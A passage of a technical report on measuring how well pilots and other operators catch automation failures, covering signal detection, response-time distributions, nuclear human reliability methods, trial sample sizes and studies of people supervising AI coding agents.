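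Trials with almost no needless interventions are harder to interpret. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss the well-known decline in detection when people watch for rare events over a long period. Needless responses should increase if people become less sensitive and decrease if they become more reluctant to respond. But if there were hardly any at the start, they can't decrease, so the tester can't tell which change took place or choose the right remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors who find fewer faults late in a shift have usually become more reluctant to reject items, and that remedies designed for this would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. To get enough needless interventions to compare, the testers of the wrong descent could include normal approaches that look suspicious because of a gust or a legitimate steep correction.

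### Rare failures and the cost of each error

In the trial, 34 of the first group's 44 interventions, or 77%, were warranted. The share was this high because one segment in six contained a failure. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would still be far too high for an airliner's autopilot, but at that rate the pilots would meet 100 failures in 100,000 approaches and catch 85. They would also intervene needlessly in 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 times. Only 85 of their 5,080 interventions, about 1.7%, would be warranted.

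A pilot with that experience would learn that a suspicion about the autopilot is almost always wrong, and would naturally trust the autopilot more and wait for stronger evidence. If the group's bias rose from 0.30 to 1.00 with no change in sensitivity, needless interventions would fall from 5% to 1% of normal approaches, but misses would rise from 15% to 37%. Even then, only about 6% of interventions would be warranted. Bias measured in a trial full of failures therefore does not reliably predict bias in service. Sensitivity should carry over better, at least if the pilots are paying as much attention.

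The best bias depends on what each error costs. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks at the sky before deciding whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a dry day and cycling in the rain are both mistakes, but they are not equally unpleasant. If correct decisions cost nothing, the standard result for the bias with the lowest average cost is:

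best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(normal segments ÷ failures) × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a miss)]

With one failure in 1,000 segments, the first group's bias of 0.30 is right if a miss is about 440 times as bad as a needless intervention. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, which is plausible when a needless intervention means another approach and a miss means a crash, the best bias is −0.86. The pilots would then catch almost 99% of failures but take over on nearly a third of normal approaches. No airline would tolerate that, and the frequent go-arounds would create risks too. No choice of bias gives an acceptable result, so the sensible response is to raise sensitivity, for example with a clearer cue or a reliable alert.

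Testers can unintentionally shift a pilot's bias toward intervening. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how a larger reward for one answer shifts a monkey's criterion, so the monkey gives that answer more often. Pilots have a similar incentive to intervene if they think the testers will praise them for catching failures and won't mind a few unnecessary go-arounds. The instructions should give unnecessary interventions the same consequences they have in service, including the delay and the report to the airline.

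### Speed against accuracy

A pilot who waits gets more evidence but has less time left to act. In the simplest model, evidence builds up steadily while random fluctuations partly cancel out, so sensitivity grows with the square root of viewing time. If sensitivity is 2.68 after eight seconds, it is 1.34 after two, and a pilot with no bias would misjudge 9% of segments at eight seconds and 25% at two. Waiting probably helps more than this with the wrong descent, because the aircraft gets further from its proper path every second.

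The deadline limits how long a pilot can usefully wait before acting. A pilot who acts correctly at nine seconds has five seconds to spare, and one who acts at three has eleven, but both level off well above 100 ft. Once pilots meet the deadline with an agreed margin, acting faster adds little safety, and rewarding speed encourages them to guess. But in a hardover close to the ground, even one second matters, and the designer may have to accept more needless interventions to gain it.

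Evidence about how time pressure affects people who supervise automation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, reviews earlier work on automation bias and concludes that the effect may depend on the task. Testers therefore can't correct for missing time pressure with a standard factor, and the trial has to give pilots as little time as the real failure would. Plotting each pilot's response time against their number of needless interventions also helps. If the fastest pilots also intervene most often in normal flight, their speed probably reflects a low threshold for acting.

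### Scoring the action and the outcome

Detection is only the first stage of a successful intervention. For the wrong descent, testers could score each stage separately:

| Stage | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The pilot responds within 14.0 s | 34 of 40 |
| First action | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls up | 29 of 40 |
| Completion | The pilot keeps pulling up until the descent stops | 27 of 40 |
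| Outcome | The aircraft stays above 100 ft and within its structural limits | 28 of 40 |

In these invented results, pilots detect 85% of failures but carry out the whole response correctly in only 68%. One more aircraft stays safe despite an incorrect response, perhaps because the pilot fought the autopilot at first but disconnected it just in time. The mismatch between actions and outcomes was much larger in Landman and colleagues' surprise stall, where most pilots began the recovery incorrectly, yet all of them recovered. Scoring only the outcome would have missed these mistakes, which might have been fatal closer to the ground.

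The lowest height is more informative than a pass or fail, since one pilot may level off at 110 ft and another at 400 ft. Testers should also record any danger the recovery caused, such as a near-stall from pulling too hard. A flight-test rating scale combines such results in a single grade, but in a simulator trial it is better to keep them separate, because each stage has a different remedy. Testers should score the outcome of needless interventions as well. Most would end in a harmless go-around, but a pilot who takes over and lets the speed decay has created a hazard.

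Most definitions of effective human oversight also put the outcome first. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), asks for a tangible, positive effect on results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, can find and correct its errors, or can work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The last requires people not to intervene when the system is working properly.

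By this standard, an operator who catches most failures can still be ineffective. In the 100,000 approaches above, the pilots caught 85 failures and intervened needlessly 4,995 times. If more than about one in 59 needless interventions led to an accident, the pilots would cause more accidents than they prevented. The proportion is surely far smaller for trained pilots on a normal approach, but it may not be for people with little training who take over an unfamiliar machine.

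### Awareness, workload and eye movements

Testers often add measures of the operator's state, hoping to learn why an intervention failed or to predict the next failure. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) used several such measures in a simulator study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Participants acted as intelligence analysts on board a self-flying aircraft, identifying ships along a coast and keeping the aircraft out of enemy ships' firing range. Most participants had no flying experience, so they resemble the passengers or mission specialists of a future air taxi more than airline pilots.

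The participants worked with two automated pilots. The Waypoint pilot flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around enemy ships by clicking on the map. The Collision Avoidance pilot steered around the ships by itself, using control barrier functions, which change the steering command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft out of a forbidden area. Each participant used both pilots in an easy scenario, with 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and a hard one, with 20 ships moving at 15 knots.

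In the easy scenario, the aircraft suffered negligible damage with either pilot. In the hard scenario, damage rose with the Waypoint pilot but stayed low in most Collision Avoidance runs. Missions took longer with Collision Avoidance, but results varied less. On a score that weighted damage and time equally, the middle half of participants' scores spanned 0.057 points with Collision Avoidance and 0.163 with Waypoint.

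After each run, Agbeyibor and colleagues asked one question to test situation awareness, the participant's understanding of what was going on. In the hard scenario, 70.3% answered correctly after flying with Waypoint and 44.4% after Collision Avoidance. In the easy scenario there was no difference. The example questions for the two hard runs were different. One asked how many red ships had appeared and accepted an answer that was off by one, while the other asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. The second may be harder, so the gap does not necessarily show that people paid less attention when the machine kept them safe. Both questions also test memory after the event, and neither covers whether the aircraft was heading into danger.

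The study included an unplanned test of intervention. In a few hard runs, the avoidance software could not find a safe path and flew on towards the enemy ships without warning. If participants did not reroute the aircraft, it was damaged. Agbeyibor and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of over-reliance, but they do not report how many participants noticed in time, so a detection rate cannot be calculated. The low average damage also depends on how they handled these runs, because their chart leaves out five extreme values and marks another five as software failures. A safety assessment should concentrate on those runs.

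Eye tracking was no better at revealing the problem. Participants looked at the control display more in the hard scenario, but their awareness did not improve, and they looked at it equally with either automated pilot. An eye tracker can show that an operator never looked at the relevant instrument and so could not have noticed the change there. Total time spent looking at a whole display is much less informative about what the operator noticed.

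A companion paper, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, tested whether any of these measures were related to better results. It covers 216 runs by 27 participants, plus two automated pilots. Awareness, trust and the number of commands participants gave had no significant relationship with damage or mission time. Heart rate variability, a common sign of mental strain, did not change clearly with difficulty and had only a weak, non-significant correlation of 0.24 with damage. With 27 people, the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship of that size.

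Workload ratings were a little more useful. Participants rated the hard scenario as much more demanding, so testers can use the ratings to check that a trial is as hard as they intended. Participants who reported more mental demand also had longer missions, with a correlation of 0.37. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the same correlation across 27 participant totals would give about 0.06, so the analysis probably treated repeated runs by the same person as independent. The longer missions may also have caused the strain rather than resulted from it.

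One of the extra automated pilots proposed new search patterns that the participant had to accept or reject. Awareness in the hard scenario was highest with this pilot, so requiring such decisions may help keep people engaged. This is promising, but testers still need to check whether a design that raises awareness scores also helps people catch more failures.

### Programmers who supervise a software agent

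*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares what programmers think they checked, what they did and what they caught. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions.

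The researchers measured three kinds of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how confident and thorough the participants said they were. *Behavioural* oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running their own tests. *Effective* oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

The three often disagreed. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking, and the researchers traced where it went wrong:

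| Stage | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. A tester who counted checks would have given the refund test no more credit than the other checks.

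Dissanayake and colleagues found ratings of thoroughness somewhat useful for comparing the same person's successes and failures. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. Eye movements and heart measures did not reliably indicate success. People's eyes settled on new points less often during successful tasks overall, but more often during successful tasks when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person.

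Time on task was a much better sign of whether participants would fix a silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They also spent more of that time not typing when they fixed the defect, probably because they were reading or thinking. A tester who rewarded speed or visible activity would have given higher scores to the attempts that missed the defect.

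The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. It also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. A visible failure may have briefly helped participants catch silent defects. They caught 12 of 24 that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people, and there was no overall difference in how often participants caught silent defects before and after a visible failure.

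The measure of effective oversight covers only planted defects, so someone who rewrote correct code out of suspicion would not score any lower. To calculate sensitivity and bias, the researchers would also need to count needless changes in the tasks without a defect.

### What carries over to fast physical systems

The programmers had no time limit and could run tests and undo their mistakes. The code also waited for their approval, whereas an aircraft keeps descending while the pilot thinks. Spending a long time checking is therefore a good sign in programming, but a pilot who does so during a wrong descent will probably not correct it in time. Half of the silent defects went unfixed even in the second round, but that result can't be used to estimate how many wrong descents pilots would miss.

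The division into stages applies well to pilots. A pilot can look at the vertical speed, see an unusual figure and blame it on a gust, much as five programmers' attempts produced evidence of a defect that the programmer did not understand. Confidence is probably a weak guide to success for pilots too, so testers should not accept a pilot's assurance that the failure would have been obvious. If people really are briefly more alert after a visible failure, that is another reason to score each pilot's first failure separately.

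Methods that require the machine to wait for a person are harder to apply to aircraft. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures automation bias by counting how often people give up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This works for a pathologist, who can record an opinion before seeing the advice, but a pilot can't do that before the autopilot acts. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, score an AI agent together with its human reviewers on reliability, cost and the share of cases people must review. In their study of medical audits, two agents were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases by themselves, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's work and 29.6% of the other's. Aircraft testers can't pause a descent for review, but they can similarly compare designs by how much monitoring a pilot must do to reach the same detection rate.

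A score can also go out of date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation wears away the skills needed to supervise it, so a trial should include some pilots who have spent a year or more watching a reliable autopilot.

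## Calculating the chance of failure and the number of trials needed

For a safety assessment, analysts have to use the trial results to estimate the probability that the operator fails to correct the problem in time. They can do this by counting failures. If 34 of 40 pilots catch the wrong descent before the deadline, the estimated chance of a miss is 6 in 40, or 15%. But a count doesn't show whether a pilot acted after three seconds or 13.9, and a trial with 40 pilots is too small to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Analysts can use more of the information by fitting a curve to the response times and calculating the share of the area under it that lies beyond the deadline.

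### From response times to a probability

Most response times cluster around a typical value, and a few are much longer. The lognormal distribution has this shape. The logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so the median and the log spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithms) describe the whole distribution. Suppose pilots respond to the wrong descent after a median of 6 seconds, with a log spread of 0.5. About two thirds then respond between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds.

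The formula for a late response is:

chance of a late response = 1 − Φ[ln(deadline ÷ median) ÷ log spread]

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the middle. The deadline for the wrong descent, calculated earlier from the aircraft's height and the pull-up, is 14 seconds. ln(14 ÷ 6) is 0.847, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.69. About 4.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.69 standard deviations above the middle, so about one pilot in 22 acts too late, even though the mean response time of 6.8 seconds is less than half the time available.

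The deadline also varies, for example with the descent rate. If the deadline has a median of 14 seconds and a log spread of 0.2, the two spreads combine to √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54, and the chance of a late response rises to 5.8%. This calculation treats the pilot's response time and the deadline as independent. If turbulence steepens the descent and also distracts the pilot, the slowest responses would coincide with the shortest deadlines, and the true chance of a late response would be higher.

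### Probability of failure to complete

Sherry and Bashatah call the chance of finishing too late the *probability of failure to complete*. They estimate it from a description of the task, so they can calculate it before anyone has flown a trial:

1. Break the procedure into steps, and each step into a cue, a decision and an action.
2. Rate each cue on a five-grade scale. The worst grade is no cue at all. Next come a cue outside the operator's view, one lost in clutter, one that stands out but has an ambiguous label, and one that stands out and has a clear label.
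3. Rate how often the operator performs the step, from always to rarely.
4. Give each step a range of possible times. Poor cues and rare steps get a longer tail of slow responses.
5. Draw a random time for every step, add them up, and compare the total with a randomly drawn time window.
6. Repeat this many times and count the share of runs that finish too late.

Drawing random values repeatedly like this is called Monte Carlo simulation. In the wrong descent, the pilot's main cue is an instrument that is in view but easy to overlook, and few pilots ever have to respond to it, so the times taken to notice it have a long tail. If the simulated response times matched the lognormal curve above, about 450 runs in 10,000 would miss the 14-second deadline.

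Sherry and Bashatah propose that regulators accept a design if the probability of failure is below 0.1%. The approach example has a probability of 4.5%, which is 45 times that limit. Pilots would need a median response time of 3.0 seconds to meet the limit with the same spread. On the same data, however, the design would pass if the designer allowed for the 95th percentile response time, 13.7 seconds, as Haworth and colleagues propose.

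Sherry and Bashatah do not derive the 0.1% limit, and no single limit can suit every failure, because some failures happen more often than others. If the wrong descent happened on one approach in a million, a 0.1% chance of a late response would mean one accident per billion approaches, close to the usual airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If the autopilot failed on one approach in 10,000, the same 0.1% would mean one accident per ten million approaches.

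An early version of the method shows how easily an estimated chance of failure can mislead. In *Design of a Procedure Analysis Tool (PAT)* (2014), Kerkoub, Johnson and colleagues simulated 15 procedures for a cockpit computer 500 times each. Three procedures exceeded the limit of 2.5% late runs. One procedure failed with 13 late runs and another passed with 12, a difference that could be due to chance. If the limit were 0.1%, an analyst would need about 100,000 runs of a procedure at that limit to get 100 late ones. A computer can do that quickly, but more runs don't make the assumed times more accurate.

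The time limit in that demonstration was a bigger problem. Kerkoub and colleagues had no actual time windows, so they set the limit at the mean of the simulated times plus three standard deviations. If every step had taken twice as long, the limit would also have doubled and the percentage of late runs would have stayed the same. The result therefore reflects the shape of the simulated distribution and doesn't show whether pilots have enough time.

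They meant the tool to pick out the procedures that most needed a trial with people. This was sensible, since they estimated that testing all the functions of a 600-function device with people would take 1,700 hours. Sherry and Bashatah would go further and base approval on the result, which requires much better evidence that the simulated times are right.

### Human reliability analysis in nuclear plants

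Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of operator failure for decades, in a field called human reliability analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its current method in 2022, in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. It separates two ways to fail. The crew may work without error but run out of time, or they may have enough time and still fail to detect the problem, understand it, choose the right response, carry it out or coordinate with other teams. The total is:

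chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of running out of time) × (1 − chance of an error)

Suppose 5% of pilots would never notice the wrong descent. Combined with the 4.5% who respond too late, this gives a chance of failure of 1 − 0.955 × 0.95, or 9.3%. Pilots who never notice therefore account for about half of the failures.

To estimate the chance of an error, analysts start with a base rate and raise it for conditions such as poor displays or fatigue. If the base rate is 1%, and one condition alone would double it and another alone would triple it, analysts add the increases: 1% × (1 + 1 + 2) = 4%. They may reduce the figure if the crew has a chance to catch the mistake. The NRC warns against doing this routinely, because the base rates already reflect people checking their own and each other's work.

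To calculate the time part, analysts compare the distribution of the time a crew needs with the distribution of the time available. In the NRC's method, the time needed ends when the plant is safe again, and the time available ends when the plant would cross a limit if nobody acted. As explained earlier, this comparison is too strict for the wrong descent, where testers should compare the pilot's response time with the deadline for action.

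In one of the NRC's examples, crews need a median of 20 minutes, and 95% finish within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow lognormal distributions, the chance of running out of time is 0.29%. If the analyst fixes the time available at 30 minutes, the chance falls to 0.013%. It rises to 2.5% if the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution with the same median and 95th percentile, which gives more weight to unusually short times.

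Fixing the deadline made much less difference in the approach example, where the figures were 4.5% and 5.8%, because the pilots' times vary far more than the deadline. In the nuclear example, the crews' times and the deadline vary by similar amounts and late responses are rarer, so they usually happen when a slow crew also has an unusually short deadline.

Analysts often have to assume a fixed deadline, even though the time available varies. In *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, Chang (2024) reports that there is little information on how it varies and suggests using fixed values for now. The NRC acknowledges in its guidance that using fixed values underestimates the risk. Suh (2021) considers a single value insufficient for severe accidents, whose physical course is uncertain.

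### Why the slowest responses matter most

The NRC recommends the lognormal curve for the time required. Analysts who have only a single estimate for a task may assume a log spread of 0.28, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from control-room data. Chang reports that the spread can be much larger for tasks under about 20 minutes, where the 95th percentile can reach six times the median. For long tasks, twice the median seems a reasonable upper limit for the 95th percentile.

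The choice matters enormously in the approach example, even if the median stays at 6 seconds:

| Assumption | Log spread | 95th percentile | Late responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear default | 0.28 | 9.5 s | 0.12% |
| 95th percentile twice the median | 0.42 | 12.0 s | 2.2% |
| Original example | 0.50 | 13.7 s | 4.5% |
| Wider spread | 0.70 | 19.0 s | 11% |
| 95th percentile six times the median | 1.09 | 36.0 s | 22% |

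The median response time is the same in every row. With the default spread from the nuclear industry, the design almost meets Sherry and Bashatah's 0.1% limit, but with the widest spread, its chance of failure is more than 200 times that limit. Even if an analyst measures the median carefully, a spread borrowed from another industry therefore largely determines the result.

The spread for pilots may well be larger than 0.5. In the light-aircraft trial described earlier, the median response to a slow nose-down drift was 12.5 seconds and the slowest was 74 seconds. In a group of about 25, the slowest person typically lies two standard deviations above the median, which suggests a log spread of about 0.9. This estimate is crude because it depends on one pilot. With a median of 6 seconds, a spread of 0.9 would make 17% of responses too late.

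Some of the spread comes from differences between crews and some from the conditions they work in. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, start with the ordinary variation between control-room crews, then adjust the curve for conditions that affect performance. The same method would help with the wrong descent, because a trial in smooth air by daylight shows only how much pilots differ in those conditions. The analyst still has to adjust for darkness and gusts.

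### Including people who never responded

Suppose 40 pilots fly the wrong descent in a simulator that lets each run continue for 30 seconds. By the end, 38 have acted and two have not. Recording a response time of 30 seconds for those two would be wrong, since they might have taken a minute or never acted at all.

Statisticians call such results *censored* because they give only a lower limit, but can still use them when fitting a curve. For a pilot who acted, they take the height of the curve at that pilot's response time. For a pilot whose result is censored, they take the area under the curve beyond 30 seconds. They then choose the median and spread that make the product of all 40 values as large as possible, which gives the curve that best fits the results.

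A single curve may still be the wrong description. With a median of 6 seconds and a log spread of 0.5, fewer than one pilot in 1,500 would take longer than 30 seconds, so two in 40 would be very unlikely. Either the spread is larger than the other 38 pilots suggest, or some pilots never notice the descent. In the second case, the analyst can estimate their share as 2 in 40, or 5%, and add it separately, which gives the 9.3% calculated above. If the trial data can't distinguish between these explanations, the analyst should report both results.

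Runs can also end early for reasons unrelated to the pilot. Suppose ten of 20 pilots respond within eight seconds, and at that moment a simulator fault stops the runs of two others. Of the remaining eight, six respond before the deadline and two do not. Half of the original group had not responded by eight seconds, and a quarter of those whose runs continued missed the deadline, so the estimated miss rate is ½ × ¼ = 12.5%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Counting the two interrupted pilots as misses would give 20%.

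The method works only if the interruption is unrelated to the pilot's performance. If the simulator stops because the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the pilot has missed the deadline, and the testers should count the trial as a miss.

The opposite mistake is to count the same people twice. The NRC method defines the time required as the time a crew takes without making errors. According to Chang, the available data also include crews that made errors, such as starting with the wrong procedure and returning to the right one later. Those crews lengthen the tail of the time distribution, and their errors are counted again in the error rate. For the wrong descent, testers can avoid this by deciding in advance whether to count a pilot who first presses the wrong button as a slow response or an error.

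### Checks against real operators

The time distributions in the nuclear method are based on data from real crews. The Pacific Northwest laboratory compared four types of curve with completion times recorded in simulator experiments, and the lognormal fitted best. NRC staff separately analyzed data that included crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway. But the crews' tasks took minutes, so the result only indirectly supports using the same curve when a pilot has 14 seconds.

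NRC analysts have also applied the method to an emergency in a confined space with 60 seconds available, which is closer to the timescale of the wrong descent. They used an estimate of the time required and a normal distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve. This can work when times vary little, but it suits the approach example badly because, under a normal curve with a median of 6 seconds and a 95th percentile of 13.7 seconds, one pilot in ten would respond before the failure began.

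The error rates have weaker support than the times. They combine simulator records, data from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Chang reports that the simulator data differ too much from sources such as maintenance records for the difference to be ignored. An NRC working group also found that analysts could not confidently rate the severity of some conditions on the method's ten-level scales. Two careful analysts could therefore reach different probabilities for the same task.

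Sherry's method has been checked less. Kerkoub and colleagues took some of their time distributions from the literature and produced others in experiments with students. For one type of memory task, they fitted a curve to 50 answers from only five people, far too few to show how slow the slowest pilots might be. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* describes a similar but larger effort for nuclear plants, in which researchers use simplified simulators to collect times for individual steps and test 13 types of curve against them.

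Bashatah and Sherry later compared simulated times with the time available in 12 accidents. They could separate accidents in which even an efficient crew would have run out of time from those in which the crew took unusually long. This helps explain the accidents, but it doesn't test the simulated times, because nobody measured how long similar crews take to complete the same procedures. The comparison also included only accidents, so it can't show whether the method would wrongly reject procedures that crews complete safely.

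A better test would be to simulate a procedure, publish the predicted times, and then have 40 crews fly it. The researchers could check the median and, roughly, the 95th percentile. They could not check a prediction that 0.1% of crews would be late, because even if it were correct, probably none of the 40 would be.

### Letting a language model build the task model

Preparing a procedure for simulation is slow. Entering the 15 procedures in Kerkoub and colleagues' study took nearly 13 hours, according to its table of results. In 2025, Sherry and Bashatah proposed using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, for this work. It would turn a manual into steps, identify the cue, decision and action in each one, rate the cues from a description of the controls, and run the simulation.

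Bashatah (2024) developed the first two stages in *A Method for Formal Analysis and Simulation of Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* and applied the wider framework to aircraft, a space station airlock and partly automated cars, with mixed results. When Sherry and Bashatah had the AI model Claude extract steps from a manual, the steps lacked triggers. For example, an instruction to take over immediately did not specify what should prompt the takeover. In a silent failure, the operator has to notice the trigger, so a simulation without it leaves out the time this takes. Sherry and Bashatah say only that a language model could, in theory, rate the cues.

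*Enabling MBSE for SOPs through Generative AI* (Abrari, Dam and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model saved time but changed the wording of procedures, added or omitted information, and needed extensive prompting to give consistent results. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and a person can find the remaining ones by comparing the steps with the manual. Software can also do some of the checking: *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs* (2025) uses a conventional planning program to test whether the generated steps connect and follow logically. This test would catch a step that depends on information no earlier step provides, but it can't show whether a busy pilot would see the cue.

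Abrari and colleagues also suggest having the language model estimate how long each step takes. This is the weakest part of the proposal, and a more capable model might not improve it. A manual doesn't contain the response times of surprised pilots, and published times vary widely with the failure and the people tested. Log spreads of 0.5 and 0.7 both seem reasonable for the wrong descent, but the first gives 4.5% late responses and the second gives 11%.

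The proposal makes more sense if the language model does less. It could draft the steps for a person to correct, and the times could come from trials. An ordinary program could do the random sampling so that other analysts can repeat the calculation exactly. Researchers could also check the model's time estimates against the results of trials that were not in its training data or prompt. Until then, its estimates are best used to decide which procedures to test first.

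### How many trials are enough

However analysts calculate the probability, it is only as good as the number of trials behind it. Suppose each pilot has the same probability p of responding correctly in time. The chance that all of n pilots succeed is pⁿ. To find the lowest success rate that is still plausible after n successes, testers usually set this chance to 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

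For 20 successes in 20 trials, p is 0.861. If the true success rate were lower than 86%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. Testers therefore say they have 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 86%.

| Trials, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Carmakers use the 20-trial case as a rule of thumb. Under the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, 20 successes in 20 driver trials count as evidence that at least 85% of drivers can control a situation. The standard accepts this as support for a grade meant for situations that at least 90% of drivers can control. Showing 90% with 95% confidence would require 29 successes in 29 trials.

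Aviation trials are often smaller still. US evaluation boards work with small groups, and GAMA suggests using three to five crews. Even if every crew succeeded, a trial with three to five crews would support a success rate of only 37% to 55%. An early NRC study was a substantial undertaking, with 24 groups of operators from three utilities taking part in simulator exercises. If all 24 groups had succeeded on an exercise, the result would still have supported a success rate of only 88%.

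If some pilots miss the failure, testers look for the miss rate at which that many misses or fewer would occur 5% of the time. For one miss in n trials, they solve this equation for the miss rate q:

(1 − q)ⁿ + n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With 19 successes in 20 trials, q is 21.6%, so the results support a success rate of 78%. To support a success rate of 95%, testers need 93 trials if there is one miss, compared with 59 if there are none. The 34 successes in 40 trials from the earlier example support a success rate of 73%.

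In a nuclear training scenario described by Chang, a cooling pump stopped and one of 14 crews did not notice. The simplest estimate of the miss rate is therefore 7%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 30% and the corresponding lower limit is 0.4%. Observers attributed the miss partly to poor practices, which is useful for improving training and may be more useful than the percentage.

These calculations assume that every trial is independent. Testing four pilots on five failures each does not provide 20 independent trials, because each pilot's habits affect all five of their results. Testers must also fix the number of trials in advance. If they respond to a failed test by discarding the results and trying another 20 pilots, a design with a true success rate of 86% has about a 19% chance of passing within four attempts, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

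A strict rule can also reject a good design. If the true success rate is 95.5%, as in the approach example before adding the pilots who never notice, all 20 pilots in a group would succeed only 40% of the time. To give such a design a fair chance, a tester has to run more trials and allow a few failures.

### When enough trials are impossible

Few manufacturers could run 2,995 trials, each with a pilot who has never seen the failure. Gathering the evidence from test flights or ordinary driving is no easier. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a prediction that a self-driving car would need to drive billions of miles to establish its safety statistics.

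One option is to make the test harder by starting the wrong descent at 400 ft instead of 600 ft, which cuts the deadline from 14 to 7.3 seconds. Twenty successes in 20 trials would then support a success rate of at least 86% within 7.3 seconds. The chance of missing the original 14-second deadline would be at most 0.9% with a log spread of 0.5, 2.2% with a spread of 0.7, and 4.6% with the widest spread in the earlier table. The gain is large in every case, but it assumes that pilots watch their instruments no more closely at 400 ft than at 600 ft. A steeper descent would be a poor way to make the test harder, because it would also be easier to notice.

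Testers can also use the measured response times along with the number of successes. Suppose the designer adds an alert, and 20 pilots respond with a median of 3 seconds and a log spread of 0.5. The success count alone supports a miss rate of no more than 14%. Fitting a lognormal curve to the same 20 results lowers that limit to about 1.5%. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the curve holds beyond the slowest pilot in the trial, which 20 results can't confirm. If one pilot in 50 would never respond to the alert, a group of 20 would probably not include one.

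Simulation is more reliable for the parts of the problem that engineers understand well. Wang and Pinto argue that human behaviour is much harder to model than machines or their surroundings. A manufacturer could therefore measure the response times of real pilots and combine them in a simulation with thousands of weights, winds and descent rates. This would give a good estimate of how the deadline varies without having to simulate the pilots' responses.

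Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new trials. Suppose 40 pilots all succeeded in a similar cockpit, and 20 more succeed in the new one. If the analyst gives the old results full weight, the 60 successes support a success rate of at least 95%. The figure falls to 93% at half weight and 86% at no weight. Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to combine the results, but someone still has to judge how similar the cockpits are, preferably before seeing the new results. Where there are no earlier trials, analysts can ask experts. An NRC report describes a small, structured exercise of this kind, part of a review that also covered the chance of running out of time. Structured questioning shows how the experts reasoned, but several of them may share a mistaken idea of how quickly people respond.

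The last option is to assume a lower success rate for the pilot and require a more reliable autopilot. Suppose the designer wants no more than one accident per billion approaches. If trials supported a 99.9% success rate for the pilot, the autopilot could fail on one approach in a million. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the designer can claim a success rate of only 86%, so the autopilot may fail no more than once in about 140 million approaches. The designer must then either recruit thousands of pilots for trials or build an autopilot that fails 140 times less often. For many designs, a better autopilot or an automatic recovery system will be more realistic.

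## Recording and rating interventions in flight tests and in service

Few manufacturers can run thousands of simulator trials, so every real intervention is worth recording. Flight tests of autonomous aircraft provide some, because a safety pilot is aboard to take over when the automation goes wrong. Airline service provides many more, but they are usually recorded in much less detail.

### What the safety pilot has to see

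A safety pilot has to see what the aircraft is doing, what the automation is set to do next and whether it still has control. In a talk published by Flight Test Safety, engineers from the light-aircraft maker Pipistrel and a Munich flight-control company said they first tested the control system for an uncrewed aircraft in a two-seat version with the same shape and engine. Motors could move the controls, but the left seat kept its ordinary instruments and mechanical controls. Lights on the panel showed the safety pilot whether the motors were connected, even if the computer's display failed.

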